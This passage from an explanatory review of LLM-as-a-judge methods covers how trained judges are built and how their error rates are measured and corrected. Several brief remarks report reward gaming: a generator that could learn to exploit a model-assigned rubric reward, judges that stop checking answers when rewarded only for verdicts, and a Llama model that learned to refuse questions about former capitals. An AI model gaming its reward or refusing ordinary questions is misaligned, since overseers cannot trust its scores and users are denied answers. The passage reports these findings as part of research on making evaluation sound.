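| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but gave sound reasoning for only 39.7%. A reward based on final answers would have given all 117 correct answers the same score, although only half of them came from sound reasoning. The standard was strict, since one unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, but a student or researcher relying on the argument would need that standard.

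Stronger models are less likely to reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers came from unsound reasoning, compared with 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Memory may partly explain why models can skip steps. When the small model had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems where it had jumped to the solution, and for 63% of those where its reasoning had failed in other ways.

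One remedy is to check each step. Guo and colleagues' ParaStepVerifier passes a solution only if a judge finds no error in any step, given the problem and the steps before it. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for finding flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. The starting score was close to what calling every solution flawed would achieve, which is about 75% on the 146 problems in the table.

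Another remedy is a rubric written for the particular problem. A general rubric might require sound reasoning, while one for the functions problem could require an argument that holds for every n and a proof that no other pair works. Such a rubric gives the judge information about the solution's structure that a final answer lacks. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score whole solutions against such rubrics and used its scores as a reward.

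Researchers compared a generator trained on a rubric reward to one rewarded only for correct final answers, using the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the rubric-trained generator found at least one sound and correct solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other, a difference of about 11 problems. It also made 71% fewer unexplained jumps to the answer. For another 21% of the problems, however, it reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning. Because a model assigns the rubric reward, the generator could learn to exploit it if trained for long enough.

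### Running tests and looking up evidence

For code, a developer can often run tests instead of comparing the program with a reference. The comparison has limited value because a correct program can look nothing like the reference, and a faulty one can differ from it by a single character. Tests avoid this problem because they check what the program does on chosen inputs, regardless of how it is written.

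Prometheus 13B gave full marks to a faulty C++ program that was meant to count how often a chosen word appears in a file. The program counts every word instead, so if the file contains "red blue red" and the chosen word is "red", it returns 3 rather than 2. Running the program once and comparing its output with the correct count reveals the error that Prometheus missed, without requiring anyone to understand the code.

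Tests can be incomplete or wrong. The faulty program would have passed a test on a file that contained only the word "red". Each test also needs a correct expected output, which is itself a small reference answer. If that output is wrong, correct programs fail. A judge that writes its own tests may not supply these outputs reliably. When judges had to pick the correct expected output on CodeJudgeBench, the largest M-Prometheus model did no better than guessing, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about a fifth of the time. Tests also can't measure whether code is readable or easy to maintain, so a judge is still useful for assessing those qualities.

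A judge can check factual answers against evidence it looks up instead of relying on memory. In Li and colleagues' test for invented facts, even strong judges that relied on memory did poorly. Zhang describes two systems that look up evidence. FActScore splits an answer into single claims and checks each against a knowledge source, while SAFE finds its evidence by searching. Both can grade answers to questions for which no one has prepared a reference answer.

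The evidence can still be wrong or incomplete, and Zhang cites work showing that the verdict depends on which source the judge receives. A judge may also disregard a retrieved page that contradicts what it learned in training, much as GPT-4o disregarded false references. A test avoids the risk of the judge disregarding evidence, because a program can compare the output with the expected result without the judge.

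## Training judges to reason about correctness

When a developer has no reference answer or program test for a question, the judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is right. Prometheus had little training in this, because it learned to reproduce feedback that GPT-4 had written to fit a preset score. In 2025 several groups instead used reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict is correct. This training requires sets of answers in which the best one is known, but no example feedback, and the trained judge doesn't need reference answers.

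### One training step

Most of these judges learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used to train its reasoning model R1. For the earlier problem about Randy's pictures, a judge might read a fluent reply that ends in 31 and a terse one that ends in 41. It writes four verdicts, with enough randomness that they differ. In the first, it redoes the addition and picks the terse reply. In the other three, it praises the clear explanation and picks the fluent reply. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0.

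The advantage of each verdict is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the verdict's reward, R̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct verdict has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the whole text of the correct verdict more likely, including the line that redoes the sum, and makes the other three texts less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the judge from changing too quickly.

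If three of the four verdicts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a correct verdict gets a larger advantage when correct verdicts are rarer.

The program that assigns the reward doesn't check the judge's reasoning. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever it wrote before the correct guess. The judge will learn to check answers soundly only if doing so earns clearly more reward than easier habits, which depends on the training pairs.

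### JudgeLRM and its GPT-4 labels

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on JudgeLM's 100,000 training examples, which GPT-4 had labelled. The judge reasons first and then scores both answers from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points if it ranks the answers as GPT-4 did and loses 1.5 otherwise. Smaller rewards encourage the right format, scores close to GPT-4's, and a gap between the scores at least as wide as GPT-4's.

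On PandaLM's human-labeled test, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM agreed with people 78.28% of the time, compared with 63.96% for the untrained model and 73.57% for a version given supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 agreed slightly more often, at 78.67%. The paper bases its claim to have beaten R1 on F1, where JudgeLRM scored 75.05 and R1 scored 72.48. Adding a bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left JudgeLRM's agreement unchanged and lowered its F1 to 71.34.

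This training counted a verdict as correct if it matched GPT-4's opinion, mostly of ordinary chat answers. Two later tests on problems with known solutions found no benefit. Xu and colleagues measured 33.71% on JudgeBench for JudgeLRM 7B and 38.86% for its base model, although JudgeLRM often failed to follow the output format. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on all 620 JudgeBench pairs, including those that Claude wrote, and reported accuracy on the verdicts a program could read. JudgeLRM scored 55.84% and its base model 57.66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

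### J4R and the order of the answers

Xu and colleagues trained their judge, J4R, on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. Three general-purpose models answered questions from MATH and from ReClor, a set of logical reading problems, and the researchers matched right answers with wrong ones to make about 10,000 pairs. They trained two versions, one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one from CompassJudger-7B, an existing fine-tuned judge.

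The training method targets judges' sensitivity to answer order. For each pair, the judge writes 16 verdicts with the right answer first and 16 with it second. The advantage of a verdict has two parts:

A = (R − R̄_all) / σ_all + (R − R̄_order) / σ_order

The first part of the advantage compares a verdict with all 32 verdicts, and the second compares it with the 16 given for the same answer order. Suppose a judge tends to pick whichever answer comes first, so that it gets 12 of 16 verdicts right when the right answer is first but only 4 of 16 when it is second. Leaving aside a small reward for format, a correct verdict has an advantage of 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 when the right answer is first and 1 + 1.73 = 2.73 when it is second. Training therefore reinforces correct verdicts more strongly when they go against the judge's bias.

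Both parts were necessary for the full gain. The first part alone left CompassJudger's JudgeBench score unchanged at 49.14%. Using only the second part, with the two orders treated as separate questions, raised the score to 51.14%. Together, the two parts raised it to 56.86% and increased the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 68.86% to 81.14%.

The next table shows how Xu and colleagues scored each judge before and after training. A judge had to be right in both orders.

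| Judge and starting model | JudgeBench, before and after | ReasoningJudgeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| J4R, from CompassJudger-7B | 49.14%, 56.86% | 37.76%, 45.04% |
| J4R, from Qwen2.5-7B | 38.86%, 52.29% | 30.21%, 41.74% |
| JudgeLRM, from Qwen2.5-7B | 38.86%, 33.71% | 30.21%, 11.87% |

J4R improved on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The version built on CompassJudger rose from 45.45% to 55.19% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, while its maths score hardly changed. This is better evidence of transfer than Singh and colleagues' results, which came from new questions in the same maths dataset.

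Training CompassJudger to imitate Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on the same questions made it worse. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its JudgeBench score to 42.86%, and DPO lowered it to 46.57%. The researchers suggest that Llama's text was too unlike CompassJudger's own and that Llama's ability limited how much CompassJudger could improve. In Singh and colleagues' study, however, DPO on GPT-4o's verdicts greatly improved the judges.

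### DeepSeek's self-written principles

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a single judge for all kinds of questions. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles, which are criteria for judging answers to the question. It then writes a critique of the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10.

An early experiment showed why judges needed training to write good principles. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had already led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o's score did not improve with self-written principles.

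The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on general instructions and on sampled judgements with the right verdict. They left out questions that were always judged correctly, since these were too easy. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on preference data from many domains, with a reward of +1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 when it didn't.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers up to 32 times, with new principles and a new answer order each time, and add up the scores. If three judgements give one answer 7, 6 and 8 and another 7, 7 and 5, the totals are 21 and 19, although the two answers tied in the first judgement. A second, scalar reward model can predict which judgements are sound, so that only scores from the better half are added.

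All the models in the table use Gemma-2-27B and compatible training data. The average covers four sets of benchmarks, and the last column gives results on the part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark with checkable answers.

| Method | Average | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 67.8 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 71.0 | 60.4 |
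| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7 even without the fine-tuning on sampled judgements, so much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On checkable answers, the scalar model beat even the filtered judgements while reading each answer only once. Writing principles seems to help a judge decide what matters in an answer more than it helps the judge check whether a calculation is right. When Qian and colleagues ran DeepSeek-GRM on JudgeBench, it scored 56.46%, about the same as a Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained as a judge.

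### Rewarding the reasons in 2026

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can stop checking answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' stated reasons with those of human experts. Before training, their model's reasons covered about 25% of the experts' points. After GRPO training with a reward for the verdict alone, coverage fell to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

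They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons matched the experts', so a right verdict with the wrong reasons received no reward. Coverage of the experts' points rose to 37%. On JudgeBench, the judge built on Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the version trained only on verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter judge improved from 70.0% to 79.1%. The method requires experts to write out their reasons, which makes the data expensive.

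In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models check whether the answers supported each reason a judge gave, whether the reasons covered the important differences, and whether they justified the verdict. They trained their judge, built on Qwen3-8B, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO rather than reinforcement learning. It got 52.0% of JudgeBench pairs right in both answer orders, compared with 48.3% for the same model trained on verdicts alone.

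Qian and colleagues trained a single model, JudgePanel, to write out a discussion among several reviewers, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Although the training data came from votes on chat replies in Chatbot Arena, JudgePanel, built on Qwen3-14B, scored 74.45% on JudgeBench and was right in both answer orders on 67.98% of pairs. JudgeLRM was also trained on chat, so training on chat can't by itself explain its poor results on hard problems. JudgePanel started from a larger and newer model, which may account for much of the difference.

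The highest JudgeBench score among these specially trained judges is 88.3%, from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages. The score fell to 83.7% when the judge could write at most 4,096 tokens, because some judgements hit the limit before reaching a verdict.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. RM-R1-32B, another reasoning judge, scored 54.29% when Xu and colleagues required it to be right with the responses in both orders, but Wang and colleagues list it at 78.8%. Comparing a judge with its own base model or control is more reliable than ranking judges across papers.

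### Scoring steps or whole answers in 14 subjects

Both judges and scalar models can evaluate a solution as a whole or step by step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared all four designs in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so their results concern the form of the judgement, not the effect of reinforcement learning.

For maths, the researchers trained models on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. For the broader comparison, they used MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each training question, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the steps. The researchers also trained the two designs that write out their checks to imitate examples from QwQ-32B, keeping only the examples whose verdicts matched the labels.

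In maths, as in earlier work, scalar models that scored each step beat those that scored whole answers, and the designs with written checks did better still. Across the 14 subjects, the two scalar designs were about equal, and written checks of each step did poorly. Written checks of whole answers gave the best overall results when the models had to pick one of many answers, with no marked weakness in any subject. The ranking also held for answers from four other generators.

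Long solutions explain part of the failure. A step-by-step judge rejects a solution as soon as it finds one bad step, so every extra step is another chance to wrongly reject a correct solution. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, a correct solution passes 82% of the time with ten steps but only 45% with 40. Solutions outside maths also tended to be longer when the generator made a mistake and recovered from it. In a maths test set, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. The step-by-step designs did especially badly on these, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

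The researchers' selection of training examples added to the problem. They kept a step-by-step example only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error, and long solutions were less likely to meet this condition. The 14 subjects yielded 171,780 whole-answer examples but only 94,156 step-by-step examples, which came disproportionately from short solutions. The step-by-step judge tended to do worst in the subjects where this mismatch in length was greatest. Faulty labels from Llama may have done less harm to this judge. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the maths labels, the scalar model that scored steps got much worse, but the judge that wrote out its step checks held up well.

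Lee and colleagues counted a solution as right if its final answer was right. A judge is therefore marked wrong for rejecting a solution that makes a mistake and later corrects it, though the rejection might be appropriate if the user needs a sound proof. The whole-answer models' accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the models weren't simply ignoring the working.

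The designs with written checks also needed less training data. When the researchers trained a separate model on each subject, both scalar designs lost much of their accuracy, while those with written checks lost little and sometimes improved.

### Whether reasoning training weakens chat judgement

Training judges on maths and logic could give them the opposite weakness to Prometheus's. Xu and colleagues found this in the version of J4R built on CompassJudger. Its accuracy fell from 83.26% to 77.83% on HHH Alignment, or 12 fewer correct judgements out of 221 pairs, and from 70.00% to 67.69% on long answers to open questions. But its accuracy rose from 64.23% to 66.91% on summaries, where the judge has to compare a text with its source.

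The same training improved the version built on Qwen2.5-7B on all three tasks, by 4 points on HHH Alignment, 12 on long answers and 9 on summaries. Qwen2.5-7B was still learning how to judge, whereas CompassJudger already had training in judging chat and could lose some of that skill.

RM-Bench has separate scores for each domain. Wang and colleagues list the following results.

| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code |
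|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, scalar reward model | 71.8% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| RRM-32B, reasoning judge | 66.6% | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| RM-R1-32B, reasoning judge | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts | 68.7% | 95.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 74.9% | 95.5% | 84.4% |

The reasoning judges score far above the scalar model in maths, but on chat two score below it and two slightly above. Reasoning doesn't have to make a judge worse at chat, but it helps much less there. The judges in the last two rows were trained on the same data, which included general conversation, and rewarding good reasons raised the chat score by six points while barely lowering the maths score. RM-Bench's chat pairs have a right answer, so they can't show whether reasoning improves judgements of taste.

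Extra reasoning can also mislead a judge on easy cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as judges with and without reasoning. Most of the gain from reasoning was in maths and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. They propose a router that decides for each question whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

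### The cost of a reasoned verdict

A scalar reward model only has to process an answer, whereas a judge must also generate its verdict one token at a time. Xu and colleagues estimate the computing needed to generate a verdict as twice the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. J4R, with 7 billion parameters and an average of 270 tokens per verdict, needs about 3.8 trillion operations. RM-R1-32B generates 1,792 tokens and needs about 115 trillion, or 30 times as many. Using the same amount of computing to generate 30 verdicts from J4R and taking the majority raised its JudgeBench score from 56.86% to 64.94%, compared with RM-R1's 54.29%. Several short verdicts from a small judge can therefore be a better use of computing than one long verdict from a large judge.

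The difference in time matters most in reinforcement learning, where the judge grades every answer the generator writes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a probe, a small classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts. By the same point in training, grading had taken the judge 24.98 hours and the probe 2.33 hours. The generator trained with the probe also scored higher on science questions, 0.643 against 0.594. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and these final scores, so the comparison may favour the probe.

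A developer who needs accuracy more than speed may not need a specially trained judge. In Xu and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, o1 scored 83.71% with prompting alone, o3-mini 76.28% and DeepSeek-R1 74.86%, while no trained judge passed 57% when giving one verdict for each order of the two answers. The gap has since narrowed, but Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher than the best specialised judge in Subramanian's study. His prompted 4-billion-parameter model, tested in only one order, did about as well as much larger trained judges when it reasoned before giving a verdict. Good general reasoning models may now already have much of the ability that these judges gain from training.

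Even a cheap general model can be enough to judge proofs when it has a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) prompted models to grade 200 olympiad proofs as pass or fail. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with human graders 85.1% of the time on average over four runs, at $0.32 per run. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time in one run, which cost $32.45. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference solution trailed the best models by about 10%, which suggests that having the reference reduced the amount of reasoning the judges had to do. More reasoning didn't always improve accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% at both its default and high reasoning settings, though the high setting cost four times as much.

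## Measuring a judge's error rate before relying on it

Public benchmarks show how a judge did on someone else's questions and generators, so a developer with a new task needs to measure two error rates on that task. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Overall accuracy combines the two and depends on what share of the answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are 88% accurate for a generator that is right 90% of the time, but 74% accurate for one that is right 20% of the time.

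### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should contain the generator's own answers to questions from the new task, because another model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The judge grades these answers with the same prompt it will use later. Program tests, known solutions or experts then supply the true labels.

Experts should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the sample was too small to rule out that this swayed the labellers.

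The developer should calculate both rates separately for each domain, difficulty level and generator. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning and judge one another's answers. The judges rejected more right answers as the problems got harder, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they accepted. False acceptances depended more on the generator, because stronger models made mistakes that were harder to detect. A judge tested on easy problems or a weak generator can therefore make more errors in use than the test suggests.

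### How many answers to label

For a 95% margin of error e around an error rate r, the number of labelled answers needed is about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / e²

| Expected error rate | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 | 897 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

For the false acceptance rate, n is the number of wrong answers. If the generator is right 80% of the time, finding 323 wrong answers takes about 1,615 labels. Each domain, difficulty level and generator needs its own sample of this size, which is easy to label with program tests but expensive with experts. The formula also assumes independent answers, so it's better to sample one answer to each of many questions than many answers to a few.

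Even if a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers in a test, its false acceptance rate could still be about 3%.

### Correcting the apparent accuracy

The share of answers a judge accepts is not the generator's accuracy. If A is the true accuracy, a is the share of right answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the apparent accuracy is

p = A × a + (1 − A) × f

With a = 0.90 and f = 0.30, a generator that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, because the judge accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones out of every 100. Solving for A recovers the true figure:

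A = (p − f) / (a − f) = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates to show that this judge overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. For example, a generator that is right 95% of the time would appear right only 87% of the time.

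Uncertainty in both error rates carries over to the corrected figure. By Lee and colleagues' formula, labelling 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones would give a margin of about nine points either side of the 50%, even if the judge scored unlimited answers. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 640 labels, 320 of each kind. Labelling 385 of the generator's answers without using the judge would give the same margin.

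If a generator is right half the time and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction saves labels only when the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough to save labels, but GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

A correction based on very few labels can give impossible results. In the catalogue audit, one dataset had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. That correction assumes the judge's error rates are the same across the whole set.

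### When the judge reverses a ranking

Error rates can also differ between generators. Call the generator in the example above A, and suppose generator B is right 55% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of B's right answers too, but only 15% of its wrong ones, perhaps because B's mistakes are more obvious. B's apparent accuracy is

0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.5625

B is five points better than A, but the judge scores it almost four points lower, at 56.25% against 60%. Correcting B's score with the judge's error rates on B gives (0.5625 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.55, its true score. Using the judge's error rates on A instead gives about 44%, which puts B even further below A.

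*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points, with each of two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
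| Corrected with each generator's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large's acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for Qwen's right answers than for its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only nine points. The correction divides by this difference, a − f, so a small value magnifies any error in the estimates. With separate rates for each model, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful.

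PPI++ starts from the accuracy of a labelled sample of the generator's own answers, then adjusts it according to whether the judge accepts a larger or smaller share of answers in the full set than in the sample. When the judge is uninformative, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies on the labels. Here PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. Lee and colleagues point out that this family of methods becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of right answers from the full set. The correction formula avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

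Fiedler recommends publishing both of the judge's error rates for each model it grades, with confidence intervals, and stating whether the correction uses the same rates for different models. In his maths comparison, the judges' performance didn't clearly differ between the two models, but using shared rates made Qwen falsely appear to be ahead when the models were almost equal.

### Estimating accuracy with bounded error rates

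*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of labelled answers with a large set that only the judge has graded. The method uses the labels to calculate a plausible range for the judge's error rates. It then searches for the accuracy and error rates that make both sets of results most probable, considering only error rates within that range.

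If a judge rejects 10 of 100 right answers and accepts 30 of 100 wrong ones, the default ranges are about 7% to 14% for false rejections and 25% to 36% for false acceptances. More labels narrow the ranges. When there are few labels, the limits keep the estimate away from implausible error rates.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. Shen and colleagues did not test maths or code. If the range excludes the true error rate, the estimate stays biased however many answers the judge grades. When most answers are right, a wrong range for false rejections harms the estimate most.

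### How prompt cues shift verdicts

A judge's error rate depends on its prompt. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on the pairs of right and wrong answers in CodeJudgeBench. They left the code unchanged but added a note to the prompt about the two answers, such as a claim that the first was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The table shows accuracy on code generation when the right program came first and when it came second.

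| Note in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right program first | Right program second | Qwen3-4B, right program first | Right program second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| First is a refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| First has a confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| First is longer and more detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

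Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averaged between 50% and 53% across the two positions with every prompt in the table, so the notes mostly changed which position it chose. Someone who tested it only with the right program first and a note praising that program's tone would have measured 93% accuracy.

A stronger GPT judge was also sensitive to added notes. It picked the correct expected output for a program test 77.5% of the time without a note, 61.0% when a note described the right answer as having rich formatting and trivia, and 62.5% when a note attributed the right answer to a well-known model.

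The developer should remove information about where an answer came from, and measure the error rates again after any change to the prompt. Repeating the same prompt also helps show how consistent the judge is. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in two identical runs on 84% of code generation pairs but only 71% of test generation pairs. The developer should count unusable verdicts separately, because they can be common. Qwen3-4B answered in the required format only about 44% of the time.

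### How the score scale changes grades

Judges that give numerical grades have a further source of error, the grading scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on 13 scales, keeping the answers and criteria the same. They converted every grade to a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages for four of the scales.

| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.74 to 1.48 |
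|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, maths | 86.5 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| AIME, maths | 70.7 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 |
| GPQA, science | 77.5 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, code | 85.1 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Arena-Hard, chat | 97.4 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 89.9 |

Some individual grades changed more than the averages did. Across the 12 alternatives to the 0-to-5 scale, 14.2% of grades moved by more than ten points. On average, grades changed more on tasks that call for more judgement, such as writing, than on those with checkable answers.

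Some scales distorted the grades because the judge tended to give familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100, whereas on the 0-to-5 scale it usually gave full marks. On MATH-500, 64.8% of grades differed by more than ten points out of 100 between the two scales. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced this share to 3.2%. The same instruction helped much less on Arena-Hard, reducing the share from 97.1% to 71.6%.

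Few developers would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but many set a passing grade, and a threshold of 80 on one scale may accept different answers from the equivalent threshold on another. Developers should therefore choose the threshold using labelled answers graded on the scale the judge will use. The effect of changing scales varied widely among the 17 judges in the study. Switching from the 0-to-5 scale to the one from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's grades by more than ten points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

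### Whether human labels are a sound standard

All these measurements depend on the labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions, with different students judging each pair in each order. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varied ability, and on 33.2% when one model wrote them all. The second figure matters more for a judge used as a reward, because reranking and reinforcement learning compare answers from a single model.

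Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard, and propose measuring a judge's consistency instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25.0% of the single-model pairs. Prometheus 2 7B changed its verdict on 59.2%, compared with 76.5% for its base model. These rates aren't directly comparable with the human figure, which measures disagreement between people rather than one judge's consistency.

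A consistency test needs no labels and is a useful first screen. Among 13 models, the less consistent ones also tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2. But consistency can't replace labels, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

People are a much better standard when the answer is easy to check. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024), human graders marked answers to trivia questions against reference answers and agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time. For maths and code, a known solution or program test is better still. Where experts have to decide, at least two should label each answer independently. If they often disagree, the judge's measured error rate partly reflects errors in the labels.

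Even when the labels are sound, a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Thakur and colleagues found that judges with high percentage agreement could give models scores 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. If a judge agrees with people on 88% of answers and all its errors are false acceptances, it overstates the generator's accuracy by 12 points.

### Which error matters for which use

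When a judge is used to rank systems, differences in its error rate between systems matter most, since errors common to all of them hardly change the order. Thakur and colleagues found that searching for the reference answer in the text ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, although it agreed with people much less often on individual answers. Errors can also cancel in an average. The catalogue judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four points, but all 24 would matter to someone using the individual verdicts.

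When a judge filters training data, false acceptances usually matter more than false rejections because they put wrong answers into the dataset. Suppose 20% of a generator's answers are right. Out of every 100 answers, the judge from the earlier example would keep 18 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the filtered data would be wrong. Eliminating its false rejections would reduce that to 55%, while halving its false acceptances would reduce it to 40%. False rejections mostly waste good answers, but they are more common on hard problems, so the filter can also leave too few hard examples.

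When a judge chooses among samples, accepting wrong answers usually does more harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent. If three of ten answers are right, it rejects all three only once in a thousand questions, but it accepts at least one of the seven wrong answers 92% of the time. False rejections become a serious problem when only one sample is right. A weaker generator can be a good choice because its mistakes are easier to filter out. In Zhou and colleagues' study of verification, filtering with GPT-4o closed 75.7% of the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and the 27-billion-parameter version.

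In reinforcement learning, both kinds of error weaken the reward signal. The example judge gives right answers 0.9 points on average and wrong ones 0.3, a difference of 0.6. Random errors of either kind reduce this difference equally. Systematic errors do more damage, as when Llama learned to refuse questions about former capitals, so the developer should check the errors for common features as well as count them.

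### Rechecking the judge during training

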